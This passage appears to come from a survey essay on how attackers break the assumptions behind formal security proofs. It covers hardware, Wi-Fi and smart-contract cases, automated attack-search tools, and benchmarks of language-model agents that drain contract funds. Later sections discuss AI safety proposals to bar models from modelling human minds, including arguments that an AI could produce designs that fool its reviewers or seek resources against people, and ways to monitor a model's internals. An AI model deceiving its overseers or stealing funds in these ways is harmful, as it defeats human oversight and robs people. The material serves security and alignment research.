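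Even this model assumed that an attacker couldn't guess the network's password. *Small Leaks Sink Great Ships* (2026) adapts it to keys that an attacker can guess, and finds another known attack that the 2020 analysis had missed. The adaptation draws on the fact that people choose weak passwords, but only crudely, since the analyst can treat every password as guessable without predicting which one anyone will pick.

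*What a Mesh* (2026) reports previously unrecognised weaknesses in the specification of the handshake in WPA3, the successor to WPA2. Formal analysis exposed them even after earlier patches. The standard now includes most of the proposed repairs.

### Ingredients of a case

MakerDAO's auctions had also contained a flaw that could be found just by reading the code carefully. In October 2019, before the launch, *Steal ALL collateral during liquidation by exploiting lack of validation in `flip.kick`* (lucash-dev, 2019) showed that anyone could start an auction with a made-up bid. The contract for shutting down the system did not check that number and would have issued free Dai against it, which the attacker could have exchanged for all the collateral the contract held. A correct proof that the auction records whatever bid it receives would not have ruled out this attack.

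In both this flaw and KRACK, one component relies on a condition that another doesn't guarantee, though each can pass its own verification. The same is true of the attack on PKCS#11 and most of the missing checks in Sancus. Finding such flaws takes only logic and care. A larger proof can close the gap because both components are already in the design, whereas no larger proof about MakerDAO's contracts could have supplied a rival bidder.

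The cases in this group are fairly easy to sort. The others have several ingredients:

| Case | Reading the design | Physical or engineering knowledge | Payoff knowledge | Knowledge of minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MakerDAO's zero bids | Nothing requires a second bidder | Bids arrive late when the network is full | A lone bidder has no reason to pay | Helps to predict how many keepers will bid |
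| Enclaves in open networks | The chip maker excludes an attacker whom the network includes | Repeated data looks the same in encrypted memory | Cheating can earn more than the equipment costs | Not needed |
| Enclaves in a large cloud | The chip maker excludes physical attacks | As above | The company would lose more than it gained | Helps to judge whether the company controls its staff |
| KRACK | A repeated message resets the packet number | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed |

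Sorting the broken assumptions is more accurate than sorting the attacks. The zero bids succeeded only because an assumption about the network, that rival bids would arrive within ten minutes, and an assumption about payoffs, that the winner would pay a fair price, were both false.

A defender who understood only the network congestion or only the bidders' payoffs might still have prevented the losses. Knowing about the congestion could have led them to give bidders several hours instead of ten minutes, and knowing about the payoffs could have led them to set a minimum price. But ether can fall further during a long auction, and a minimum price set from a delayed feed may be too high for anyone to accept.

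## What automated search has found without a model of people

A program can also search for escapes, and its designers know what they put into it. If a program that contains nothing about people finds a false assumption, finding it didn't require knowledge of minds. But the people who set up the search still have to tell the program what counts as success, which actions it may try and what to try them on, so part of the knowledge may come from them.

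### Learning how Sancus behaves

In *Bridging the Gap*, Busi and colleagues presented ALVIE, a tool that looks for attacks on the Sancus processor that a 2020 theorem about the processor rules out. It runs short programs, records what an attacker could observe, and builds a description of the processor's behaviour from those records.

The researchers first described the enclaves to test. Each one compares a secret with zero and then takes one of two branches, which contain the same command *c* and the same one-cycle pause in opposite orders:

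secret is 0: *c*, then pause

secret is not 0: pause, then *c*.

Both branches take the same time and have the same effect, so an attacker who can look only after the enclave finishes should learn nothing. The researchers gave ALVIE nine choices for *c*, including writing to unprotected memory, switching off interrupts and resetting the processor.

They also described two attackers. The basic one starts a timer, runs the enclave, and then reads the timer, the registers and unprotected memory. The advanced one can also schedule interrupts at various moments and try to resume or restart the enclave when the model forbids it. ALVIE searches for a case in which the advanced attacker can tell the two secrets apart and the basic attacker can't. According to the theorem, there is no such case.

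ALVIE represents the processor's behaviour as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with a rule for each action. The rule gives the observable result and the next state. ALVIE needs four automata, one for each combination of attacker and secret. To build one, it tries sequences of actions and constructs an automaton that reproduces all the results so far. It then runs random sequences on the processor, and whenever the automaton predicts the wrong result, ALVIE corrects it and checks again. The *r*th round of checking uses

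(1/*ε*)(ln(1/*δ*) + *r* ln 2)

random sequences, rounded up, where *ε* is the error rate the researchers will tolerate and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. They set both to 0.01, so the first round has 530 sequences and the tenth has 1,154. With at least 99% probability, the finished automaton is wrong about no more than 1% of sequences.

That guarantee applies to sequences drawn at random the way ALVIE draws them. An attacker chooses deliberately and needs only one sequence that works, so a search that finds nothing is weaker evidence than a proof.

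The experiments ran on a cycle-by-cycle simulator of the processor, generated from Sancus's own hardware code. They took between an hour and a couple of days on a large server. Such a simulator can reveal timing errors in the design, but it doesn't model temperature or supply voltage, so ALVIE couldn't have found anything like the spotlight attack on Java.

On the original version of Sancus, ALVIE found six of the seven differences that Bognar, Van Bulck and Piessens had found by hand. It missed the seventh, that software can create several enclaves, because it did not yet have an action for creating a second one. In ALVIE's runs on later versions, each of the six attacks stopped working at the patch meant to fix it and didn't return.

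The latest version contained all the patches, but ALVIE found two more attacks on it. In one, an enclave accesses unprotected memory, which resets the real processor, whereas in the model control passes to an exception handler. In the other, the enclave resets the processor directly, which the model forbids. The basic attacker sees a reset for either secret. But if an interrupt arrives between the two possible reset times, the attacker's handler runs for one secret and not for the other.

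Like the 2024 correction to the theorem, handling these violations as the model does would only make the leak visible to the basic attacker too. The processor could instead ignore forbidden accesses and resets, which would prevent both attacks but require a new proof.

ALVIE contains no information about the engineers who built Sancus or about anyone who might attack it. But ALVIE depended on people who knew processors well enough to include a reset in the list of commands. When they left out an action, as with the second enclave, it missed the corresponding flaw.

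### Testing processors against a list of permitted leaks

Intel doesn't publish the hardware code of its processors, so researchers have to experiment on the chips. *Revizor* (Oleksenko, Fetzer and colleagues, 2021) tested them against a speculation contract, a precise statement of what a processor may leak. One contract allows an attacker to learn the memory addresses that a program really uses, but nothing about instructions that the processor starts and then abandons, which Spectre exploits.

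Let Contract(*P*, *d*) be the list of everything that may leak when program *P* runs on input *d*. Let Attack(*P*, *d*, *c*) be what an attacker actually observes when the processor starts in internal state *c*. The processor complies if, for every program, every pair of inputs and every internal state,

Contract(*P*, *d*) = Contract(*P*, *d′*) implies Attack(*P*, *d*, *c*) = Attack(*P*, *d′*, *c*).

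For example, suppose a program reads item *x* of a list that starts at address 100. Then, only if *y* is less than 10, it reads item *y* of a list that starts at address 200. Take *x* = 10, and let *y* be 20 in one run and 30 in the other. The second read should never happen, so the contract permits the same leak in both runs, the address 110. But if the processor wrongly guesses that *y* is less than 10, the attacker observes

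110, 220 in the first run and 110, 230 in the second.

The processor has therefore broken the contract. Revizor generates random programs and inputs, starting with short ones, and looks for such pairs. It compares one observed leak with another, so it needs no description of the processor's internals.

Revizor took less than two hours on average to find each of four known attacks, including two forms of Spectre. The researchers then loosened the contract to permit the known leaks, and Revizor found new variants. They say it was fast because many different programs expose the same leak, so a random search needs to hit only one of them.

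They also used it to test an assumption behind some recently proposed defences, that writing to memory doesn't change the cache until the processor has committed to the write. The random search showed that this was false on an Intel design called Coffee Lake, and errors of this kind lead to escapes.

Revizor outputs a program and two inputs, and a person still has to work out which assumption they violate. People also chose to observe leaks with a known method of watching the cache, which would miss any leak that leaves no trace there.

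### Searches for new side channels and Rowhammer patterns

*Osiris* (Weber, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2021) searches for new timing channels. It describes a side channel as three steps. The first puts some part of the processor into a known state, the second may change that state, and the third takes a different amount of time depending on whether the second ran. Osiris fills the steps with instructions from a machine-readable list, times the third step with and without the second, and reports large timing differences.

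In more than 500 hours on five Intel and AMD processors, Osiris rediscovered known side channels and found four new ones. One involves the instruction that produces random numbers. Weber and colleagues used this channel to send about 95 bits per second between two virtual machines in Amazon's cloud that were supposed to be isolated. Another defeated a protection that hides where the operating system keeps its data, even on recent Intel processors that had stopped most earlier attacks of this type.

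The researchers built these attacks themselves after Osiris had found the channels. The search was also narrow, because it allowed only one instruction per step. Osiris could find five of the twelve known side channels the researchers list. The other seven need longer sequences, particular memory addresses or two programs running at once.

AutoCAT searches for cache attacks using reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and gradually comes to prefer those that earned a reward. *Efficient RL-based Cache Vulnerability Exploration by Penalizing Useless Agent Actions* (2025) describes it as the first system to use the method for this purpose. The program can read a memory location and time the read, remove an item from the cache, let the victim run, or guess which address the victim used. After each action, it observes whether its access found the data in the cache. A guess ends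 the attempt, and training aims to make the guesses correct. The designers could take this goal from an ordinary confidentiality specification, which already forbids an attacker from learning the victim's secret.

Rowhammer is harder to search for on DDR4 memory because manufacturers keep their defences secret. Jattke, van der Veen and colleagues noticed in *BLACKSMITH* that every published attack activated its chosen rows at a uniform rate, and that the defences exploited this. They therefore had a program vary the timing, frequency and intensity of the activations for different rows. The resulting patterns flipped bits on all 40 devices tested. That was 2.6 times as many devices as the best earlier method worked on, according to the researchers' *Poster*. The new patterns also caused 87 times as many flips on average.

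The researchers had the insight about uniform rates, and the program found patterns that would have been tedious to find by hand. Both relied on how memory behaves. Manufacturers' secrecy slowed the search but couldn't prevent it, because anyone who owns a memory chip can run millions of experiments on it.

### Searching contracts for a profit

Programs that search for attacks on smart contracts usually look for a way to increase the attacker's balance, which is also the profit condition for an oracle attack. They test attempted thefts on a local copy of the blockchain, where the attempts cost nothing and harm nobody.

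*FlashSyn* (Chen, Beillahi and Long, 2024) automates the search for attacks that use flash loans. It approximates how each contract function changes balances, uses that approximation to find a profitable sequence of calls, and then runs the sequence. If the real result differs from the prediction, it improves the approximation and searches again. It doesn't use a language model. The researchers tested it on two practice puzzles and 16 protocols that had suffered flash loan attacks.

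Later systems use language models, which can read a contract's code and write an attack as a program. Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system called A1 that lets a model fetch code, inspect balances and test its attempts on past states of the blockchain. Each attempt starts with large reserves of the main currencies, so the model doesn't have to arrange a flash loan. If *B*₀(*t*) is the starting balance of token *t* and *B*₁(*t*) the final one, success requires

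*B*₁(*t*) ≥ *B*₀(*t*) for every token *t*,

and the profit is the increase in the blockchain's own currency, such as ether. After a failure, the model receives a record of what went wrong, and it has up to five attempts.

Six models tried each contract twice. *V2E* (2026) reports that a reconstruction of A1 from its published description succeeded on 22 of the same contracts, compared with 26 for the original. That suggests the result doesn't depend much on details that Gervais and Zhou kept private.

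In late 2025 Xiao, Killian and colleagues worked with Anthropic to test ten models on a larger collection of contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. An agent had an hour per attempt and eight attempts per contract. To pass, it had to raise its balance by at least 0.1 ether, or 0.1 units of the equivalent currency on another blockchain, so that a tiny profit on price differences wouldn't count.

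EVMbench (OpenAI, *Introducing EVMbench*, 2026) measures how well agents find flaws, repair them and use them to drain a contract's funds. It draws on 117 flaws from professional audits and public audit competitions. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) added 22 real thefts that happened after every tested model had been released. *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collected 541 real incidents and used 200 of them to test exploitation.

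| Tested by | Cases | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 18 | A flash loan attack | 16 |
| Gervais and Zhou | 36 | A gain in the blockchain's currency and no loss in any other token | 26, by six models together |
| Xiao and colleagues | 405 | A gain of at least 0.1 in the blockchain's currency | 207, by ten models together |
| OpenAI | A subset of 117 flaws | Draining the contract's funds | A score of 71.0% for the best agent |
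| Peng and colleagues | 22 | A net profit | 0, by five agents together |
| Huang and colleagues | 200 | The agent's profit as a share of the real thief's, up to 100% | An average of 43.7% for the best agent |

Models have quickly become better at draining funds from smart contracts. On EVMbench, a model from February 2026 scored 71.0% at this task, compared with 33.3% for one released about six months earlier. Xiao and colleagues found that the money their agents could steal had doubled roughly every 1.3 months over the previous year. But such totals depend heavily on how much money a few vulnerable contracts held. In the part of Xiao and colleagues' test that used recent thefts, two contracts accounted for 92% of the money. A single contract accounted for about the same share in Gervais and Zhou's test.

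Most of these thefts exploited ordinary programming errors in contracts that nobody had proved correct, so they didn't escape a verified model. Huang and colleagues attributed 23% of their incidents to price manipulation, the cause most like the bZx attack. The rest came from accounting errors, missing permission checks and similar flaws.

Xiao and colleagues also let two models search 2,849 recently deployed contracts with no known flaws. Each model found the same kind of simple mistake in two of them. In one contract, a function meant only to calculate a user's reward also credited the user with tokens, because the developers had left out the keyword that makes a function read-only. In the other, anyone could claim fees if the rightful recipient hadn't registered an address. The two exploits were worth $3,694 in total, and running one of the models on all the contracts cost $3,476.

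A defender could find either flaw by reading the code. The rising balance distinguished these two flaws from the many harmless oddities that a model might otherwise have reported.

### Where the goal is harder to write down

Agents are worse at defending contracts than at stealing from them. OpenAI reports that they perform best when the objective is explicit and they can keep trying until the funds are gone. When asked to list every flaw, they sometimes stop after finding one.

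Repair is harder still, because a good patch has to stop the theft without affecting honest users. Huang and colleagues tested each patch by replaying the original attack, which had to fail, and past legitimate transactions, which had to succeed. The agent with the best exploit score passed both tests on 23.4% of contracts. Another agent, running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, blocked 98.9% of the attacks, but only 1.1% of its patches also let the legitimate transactions through.

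Past transactions are a rough substitute for a description of what users need, because they record what people did with the contract but not which of its other functions someone will need later. A designer would have to know what the contract is for to write a complete test.

### Attacks the models may have remembered

Many of these thefts were public before the models' training ended, so a model could have read an analysis of the attack it was supposed to discover. Peng and colleagues note that about 36 of EVMbench's 40 sets of contracts came from competitions that ended before August 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026), a contract auditing firm, raised the same objection. It also examined some of the newer material and judged that four of the flaws listed as serious couldn't be exploited.

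Peng and colleagues' own test avoids the problem because the thefts happened after the models' release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the five agents turned any of them into a profitable attack. Xiao and colleagues looked separately at 34 thefts from after their models' training data ended, and their agents succeeded on 19.

The two results are hard to reconcile, although the tests differed in several ways. Xiao and colleagues gave their agents a million units of the blockchain's currency and put the source code and balances in the instructions. Peng and colleagues' agents had to look up the balances and obtain the tokens for the attack themselves. Both tests included so few recent thefts that the choice of incidents could also have made a large difference. Stronger models have come out since both tests, so the 19 successes are more informative about what AI can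 do now than the failures are.

Help from people makes a large difference. a16z crypto's *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?* describes a test of an AI agent on 20 price manipulation attacks. When the agent could look up later transactions, it succeeded on 10, partly by finding the real thief's transaction and studying it. Without that access, it succeeded on two. Still without it, but with written guidance on types of attack and how to carry them out, the agent succeeded on 14. a16z crypto had derived that guidance from the same 20 attacks, so the improvement is probably larger than it would be on new ones.

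*EvoPoC* (2026) reports success rates of at least 78% for every model tested, and 89.8% for the best, when the models could consult an organised store of knowledge about exploits. Huang and colleagues told their agents which function was faulty and what type of flaw it had before asking for an exploit. These results are useful for measuring whether an agent can finish an attack, but the hints removed much of the work of identifying the false assumption.

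### What models learned from human writing

Testing a general-purpose language model only on recent thefts prevents it from recalling the answer, but it can still use what it has learned about people. Its training data includes novels, arguments, news reports and confessions of fraud as well as computer code. Its success at finding a flaw therefore can't show that an AI limited to science and engineering, and barred from modelling human minds, would have found it too.

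The other tools, ALVIE, Revizor, Osiris, AutoCAT, Blacksmith and FlashSyn, don't have this problem. They contain instructions, measurements and arithmetic. Their designers chose what to search for, but contributed only engineering knowledge and, for FlashSyn, the goal of making money.

A comparison by Gervais and Zhou gives some indication of how much a language model adds. They ran A1 on 27 incidents from an existing collection and compared it with ItyFuzz, a conventional tool that tries large numbers of varied inputs. ItyFuzz succeeded on 10 incidents (37%) and A1 on 17 (63%), so a search that used no human writing found more than half as many attacks as the language models did.

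It isn't clear what accounts for the other seven. Language models can read comments and function names, plan a sequence of steps and recall how similar contracts failed. None of this obviously requires understanding anyone's beliefs. But a model may have learned what programmers tend to forget, such as the missing keyword that Xiao and colleagues' agents found. This is knowledge of people in a weak sense, and it would help a model decide where to look first, though a model trained only on code might learn the same pattern as a fact about code. All the language-model tests described here used general-purpose models, so they can't distinguish between these explanations.

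The tests also exclude the attacks for which knowledge of minds matters most. Xiao and colleagues removed thefts that relied on social engineering or stolen keys. Gervais and Zhou left out any attack that needed a private key or an administrator's permission. Both sets of conditions would have excluded the Bybit and Drift thefts, so an agent's score on such a test, high or low, is not evidence of whether it could have foreseen them.

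In a November 2026 survey of language models in software security, also titled *SoK*, Lbath, Suri and colleagues similarly left out social engineering because its results can't be checked for correctness the way software vulnerabilities can. They found that by October 2025, agents had discovered, confirmed and repaired real vulnerabilities without human help. They also recount Anthropic's April 2026 report that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, almost always without human intervention.

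An agent can test an exploit on a copy of a blockchain thousands of times and know each time whether it worked. It can't test a fake trading firm this way because it has no copy of Drift's council. A company can test its real signers with a disguised transaction, but they remember earlier tests and talk to each other, so a second test doesn't repeat the conditions of the first.

Even a copied blockchain leaves out people whose reactions can determine whether an attack is profitable. EVMbench replays an agent's transactions one after another on a local network where nobody else trades, and it excludes attacks that depend on precise timing. A search there would always give the lowest possible cost for an attack on a lender that averages prices over time, because no other trader would push the price back after the attacker moved it.

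## Which knowledge an AI barred from modelling human minds could supply

A copied blockchain leaves people out because they can't be copied. Some AI safety researchers would leave them out deliberately, by building a restricted AI that works only on science and engineering and never models a human mind. Such an AI would be poorly equipped to befriend a council for six months and trick it into signing something, but it might be just as poorly equipped to warn the council that someone else was doing so.

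### The case for leaving human models out

In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute urged safety researchers to put more effort into designs that don't model people. Kumar and Garrabrant use "human models" to mean models of what people value or approve of, and imitations of how people think and behave.

Their main argument is about audits. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and people review the design before building it. An AI that knows what reviewers find convincing may produce a design that looks good instead of one that is good. For example, suppose 10% of an AI's designs are good and the reviewers approve all of those, plus 5% of the bad ones. The chance that an approved design is good is

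0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05) ≈ 69%.

If the AI has learned to please its reviewers and they approve half of its bad designs, the chance falls to

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50) ≈ 18%.

This matters little for a formal proof, because a proof checker examines every step and has no preferences to exploit, but it matters more for a list of the proof's assumptions, because people have to judge whether the list is complete.

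Leaving human models out doesn't remove the problem entirely. If people keep rejecting an AI's designs and rebuilding the AI until a design passes, they may end up selecting one that fools them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker.

They would also prefer that a malfunctioning AI not know much about people, because it could use a good psychological model to work out "what mistakes we might make, or what loopholes we might overlook". But the same knowledge would help the AI's operators foresee a social attack, and a defender of Bybit's wallet would have wanted it.

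### STEM AI

Evan Hubinger, then also at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, turned the idea into a design called STEM AI (for science, technology, engineering and mathematics). Developers would train a model only on abstract problems in these fields and use transparency tools, which examine a model's internal workings, to check that it isn't modelling anything else (Hubinger 2020, *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*).

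Hubinger doubts that the training goal is safe in itself. The best possible solver of science problems would probably seek resources and freedom from interference, which would put it in conflict with people. The hope is that a model that never considers the outside world won't reach that point, but a model that thinks only about permitted subjects could still build a second model without that restriction. Hubinger suggests either preventing the model from pursuing any internal goals or making sure that it doesn't care about the later consequences of its answers.

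Whether STEM AI could compete with other systems was an open question in 2020. Hubinger thought the restriction could severely limit its uses, but that advances in fields like protein folding or nanotechnology might be valuable enough to make up for this. STEM AI was the only one of the 11 proposals that couldn't help align later AI systems, since that work involves thinking about people. It might even make matters worse by speeding up technology, including AI, without making AI safer.

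A related proposal, Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, would let an AI model minds only in approved, simple ways. That requires a reliable way to detect every attempt to model a human, including attempts to model things that humans partly affect. In computer security, people affect almost everything, since they write the code, set the prices and choose the passwords. A commenter on the page thought it would be shocking if developers gave up so much usefulness for safety.

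### Shah's reply

Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to Kumar and Garrabrant on similar grounds. Shah measured an AI's usefulness by how much it knows about what people want. Each bit of that information halves the number of behaviours the AI has to choose from, so ten bits reduce 1,024 possibilities to one. Having a good idea of what people want requires understanding them well, so an AI that doesn't understand them has fewer bits and will be less useful.

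Formal verification partly avoids this objection, because the specification supplies many of the bits. An AI that looks for ways to break seL4's integrity theorem doesn't have to guess which changes to memory its users would dislike. Shah accepted that tools working from formal specifications might be an exception, but expected their usefulness to be limited. They reach that limit when the specification is incomplete. For example, an AI that knew only the loose specification of the "inc" function would have no reason to object if the function subtracted one.

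Shah also doubted that the ban would make much difference unless its supporters could stop everyone else from building more useful systems first. Defenders already face a similar problem, since an attacker is free to use an AI that models people very well.

Garrabrant and Shah discussed the subject again in February 2021. By then Garrabrant's main reason for the ban was that it would make an AI easier to supervise. An inspector might be able to tell thoughts about physics from thoughts about people, but would find it much harder to tell an AI that models people to help them from one that models them to manipulate them.

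Shah thought that how much an AI learns about people depends mostly on its task. It needs to know little about them to work on physics but a lot to work in marketing. But Shah came to agree that its training can matter too. If people grade the steps of its reasoning as well as its answers, it learns something about the graders. A strict ban on modelling human minds would therefore rule out a useful form of supervision, and an AI trained without that supervision might reason in ways that nobody understands.

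This loss affects security research less than many other fields, because a test on a device can often show whether an answer is correct without a human judge. But the test can't show how the AI arrived at the answer or what else it was considering.

Both researchers thought the ban probably wouldn't work. Garrabrant still wanted people to investigate it because the alternatives also looked bad to him, whereas Shah was more hopeful about the alternatives. Shah also thought a restricted AI would be fairly safe if it were somewhat more intelligent than people, but frightening if vastly more intelligent. If it had goals of its own, it might learn about people very quickly once that became useful.

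Interest in the idea seems to have faded. More than 40 later forum posts and comments link to *Thoughts on Human Models*, but only two date from after 2022. A newer proposal, Scientist AI, instead separates prediction from the pursuit of outcomes, according to *AI Safety* (2026). Such an AI could presumably predict what people will do, as long as its predictions served no aims of its own.

### Three versions of the ban

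How much a restricted AI could help a defender depends on whether the ban forbids data about people, representations of what people believe, or representations of any opponent with goals.

One way to bar an AI from a subject is to remove that subject from its training text. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this with dangerous biology in *Deep Ignorance*, filtering out about 8% of the documents in the main training set. The resulting models knew little about the subject, were no worse at unrelated tasks, and resisted relearning the subject through 10,000 steps of further training on the missing material. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic likewise reduced a model's knowledge of weapons while preserving its useful abilities.

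Knowledge of human minds would be much harder to filter out of training text than knowledge of pathogens. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts from a small part of the training text, but not for general tendencies such as toxicity. Information about how people think is spread through nearly everything they write. A model can also reconstruct some of what its developers removed. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) found that models trained only on the results of individual coin flips could report whether the coin was biased, although inferences of this kind were unreliable. A model trained on millions of corrections to programs might similarly infer what programmers tend to forget.

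A strict ban on data leaves physical knowledge mostly intact, because measurements and circuit designs aren't about people. It leaves only part of payoff knowledge. The AI could work out from a lender's rules what fraction of a pool's dollars an attacker has to add to profit from manipulating its price. But it couldn't look up the pool's balance to turn that fraction into a sum of money, because the balance records what people have chosen to trade. It would have no knowledge of minds except what a user included in a question. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it that way.

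One version of the ban would let the AI see prices, balances and records of trades, but forbid it to represent what anyone thinks. To enforce this, developers would have to find the part of the model that represents beliefs, which might not be separate from the rest.

Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, gave a language model three kinds of puzzle. In the first, Alice sees a food truck on Elm Avenue and leaves. Bob then moves the truck to Juniper Lane, and the model has to say where Alice will look for it. In the second, a photograph of the truck replaces Alice's belief. The third is a short Python program that stores a list, changes it and then retrieves an earlier copy.

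Largely the same components of the model detected that something was out of date in the belief puzzles, the photograph puzzles and the Python programs. The researchers then altered these components while the model answered questions about beliefs. A signal taken from the photograph puzzles changed the answers slightly more than one taken from the belief puzzles, and a signal from the Python programs had about three-quarters of the effect.

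If developers disabled these components, the model might lose track of Alice's belief, but it might also lose some physical knowledge. In the cache attack on the ARMv7 hypervisor, the hypervisor approved an outdated copy of a page table while the processor used a different one, a mismatch like the one between Alice's belief and reality. Sahin and colleagues studied two models on simple puzzles and don't rule out that other components deal only with beliefs, so it may be possible to separate the two kinds of knowledge more cleanly.

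Developers could instead leave the components intact and monitor the model for reasoning about human minds. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which researchers could read a character's belief from the internal activity of two small models, separately from the true state of the world. But the representations of belief changed with details of wording that shouldn't have mattered, so a monitor that relied on them might miss some cases. A model's statements about minds are an even worse guide. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026) found that safety training changes how readily models attribute minds to themselves and to animals, and that this tendency is separate from their ability to reason about beliefs.

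The widest version of the ban also forbids the AI to represent any opponent with goals, even an imaginary, non-human one. When a listener raised the possibility in 2021, Garrabrant and Shah both thought a cautious design should exclude reasoning about agents in general. Otherwise, an AI might plan against whoever was running it without knowing they were human.

An AI under this ban could also supply physical knowledge. seL4's confidentiality proof covers every instruction a hostile program could run, and a defender can check all of these without assuming that the program has a goal. It is less clear whether the AI could supply payoff knowledge. Hubinger points out that a model that can answer "what is the best action for agent *A*?" probably has to search for the best action itself. A program that looks for the most profitable sequence of calls to a contract does the same kind of search,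 whether or not anyone labels the result an attacker. If the ban permits that search as ordinary mathematics, the AI can still find attacks like the one on bZx, but it can't work out how rival traders or bidders would respond to each other, because that requires modelling several parties with goals.

| Version of the ban | Physical knowledge | Payoff knowledge | Knowledge of minds |
|---|---|---|---|
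| No data about people | Kept | Formulas kept, current prices and balances lost | Lost, unless a user supplies it |
| No representation of beliefs | Kept, if developers can spare the components that detect outdated copies | Kept, except where a result depends on what people expect of each other | Lost |
| No representation of beliefs or of opponents with goals | Kept | Kept for a single search for profit, lost where several parties respond to each other | Lost |

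### Whether a defender needs knowledge of minds

A supporter of the ban could argue that defenders lose little by it:

1. People can test assumptions about devices on the devices themselves.
2. They can test assumptions about payoffs against rules, balances and prices.
3. They can't test assumptions about conduct without involving people, but they can replace those assumptions with the worst case, in which people do anything their access permits.
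4. Designers can afford to plan for the worst case.

If all four premises are true, a restricted AI could help with every kind of escape, because it would supply the physical and payoff knowledge itself and nobody would need knowledge of minds. This argument is strongest if the AI is barred only from modelling beliefs, since it could then still use prices and balances.

Testing a device reveals a flaw only if someone thinks of the right test. The factory test for memory chips stopped far too early to reveal Rowhammer, and ALVIE missed a flaw in Sancus because ALVIE's designers had left an action out of the tests.

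A restricted AI could reduce this problem by testing a proof's assumptions one at a time at the limits of what the hardware allows, instead of at the levels its designers expected. It might still overlook a condition that nobody had thought to vary, such as room temperature. But thinking of such a condition takes more knowledge of devices, so this possible oversight doesn't count against the ban. Knowing the engineers would, at most, help someone guess where to look first.

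An AI barred from modelling human minds could still calculate an attack's payoff within a single transaction. Prices, and therefore payoffs, depend on what people have chosen to pay, but nobody else can act until the transaction is over, so the AI can treat the prices as fixed.

Over longer periods, the AI needs to know whether people will still want an asset tomorrow. It can calculate part of the answer from what buyers have already committed. A pool that holds $5,000 can't pay out more than that, no matter how many tokens someone sells to it or how high its quoted price is. That limit would be reason enough for a lender to refuse an obscure token as security for millions of dollars. But the AI can't use the same calculation to tell whether holders of a large, popular token are about to lose confidence in it.

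**Replacing conduct with the worst case.** A manipulation's profitability can depend on how fast other traders react, so calculations that seem to be only about payoffs can also depend on traders' conduct. But the third premise omits the possibility that an AI could estimate these reactions from past trades without representing what any trader believed.

An AI barred from modelling people's beliefs could still estimate their reactions from data, unless the ban also covered that data. These estimates are least reliable in a panic, so a careful designer would still want to know what happens if nobody reacts.

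A designer who plans for the worst case may find that no useful guarantee is left to prove, as when every member of a council might sign anything. The designer then has to add a limit that the members can't override, and such limits have drawbacks.

Suppose an exchange holds $300 million and lets at most $10 million leave each day. If somebody notices a theft within two days, the thieves get no more than $20 million. But if honest customers ask for $60 million on one day, some of them have to wait until the sixth day. A limit of $60 million a day would remove the wait but raise the possible loss to $120 million.

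A restricted AI could calculate these figures for any limit, but to choose one, the exchange has to judge how many customers might panic, how long they would tolerate a delay and how quickly its staff would notice a theft. The worst case costs almost nothing for a wallet that only pays a few fixed addresses. The fourth premise is probably false for a council that needs discretion, as Drift's did, because deceived members can misuse that discretion.

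### What a restricted AI could have warned about

For each of three cases, we assess what a restricted AI could have worked out from records that existed before the attack, because these give a fairer test than hindsight.

If the AI's knowledge of memory chips had stopped before 2014, it would have lacked Intel's patent applications on Rowhammer and the measurements by Kim and colleagues. It could still have used IBM's 1996 studies of memory errors, Govindavajhala and Appel's attack on Java, the published factory tests and the standard refresh interval. It could also have tested chips if someone had connected it to them.

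The AI could have used these to warn that the proof assumes that using one row of memory leaves the others unchanged. It could have added that the factory test checks this for a thousand writes, while a program can activate a row about 1.1 million times between refreshes, and recommended testing the chips at that rate.

The test would very probably have found errors, since Kim and colleagues found them in every module they tested from 2012 and 2013, though their results came too late to be a reason for running the test. People would have had to provide the equipment, treat the errors as a security problem and pay for a remedy. All three versions of the ban permit this warning, but it is uncertain whether the AI would have ranked it above hundreds of other warnings.

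Before November 2020, the AI could have read the rules of Compound's lending contract, the public balances and OpenZeppelin's audits. The July 2020 audit described the single-source oracle and its check against an average price. The AI could also have known that Dai rose 10% in March.

If the reported price of Dai rises by a fraction *x*, a borrower who owes Dai against other assets and uses a fraction *u* of the borrowing limit becomes open to liquidation when

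*u*(1 + *x*) > 1.

A repeat of March's 10% rise would therefore expose anyone using more than 91% of the limit, and a 20% error would expose anyone using more than 83%. With the 8% bonus, a 20% error would let a liquidator exchange $100 worth of Dai for about $130 of collateral. The AI could have listed the accounts at risk and added up their possible losses, but under a ban on data it could have produced only the inequality. A ban on modelling opponents would have made no difference, because an honest buyer could push up the price as easily as a manipulator.

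People would still have had to decide whether liquidating a sound borrower counts as a failure, since the contract's rules allowed it. They would also have had to choose a remedy. One option, fixing the price of Dai at $1, is dangerous if holders might lose faith in Dai, and a restricted AI can't judge how likely that is.

For the Safe signing page before February 2025, the AI could have used the wallet contract's code, the 2023 log with its assumption about delegatecalls, and Reith and Fritsch's audit of Squads. It would also have needed Bybit to describe how its signers worked.

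The AI could then have traced all three signatures back to one web page and seen that a single delegatecall could replace the wallet's rules. Under the worst-case assumption that the signers approve whatever the page sends, it could have concluded that anyone who controls the page controls the money. It would not have needed to predict what these three signers would do.

This warning depends more on hindsight than the other two do. The log concerns the contract, and the audit a different wallet and misleading descriptions. Neither gives a specific reason to suspect the page that Bybit's signers shared, although a defender who traced the signatures would have found it.

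Bybit would have had to find out whether its signers checked their devices. Someone at the company would also have had to decide whether it could do without delegatecalls, which it sometimes used legitimately.
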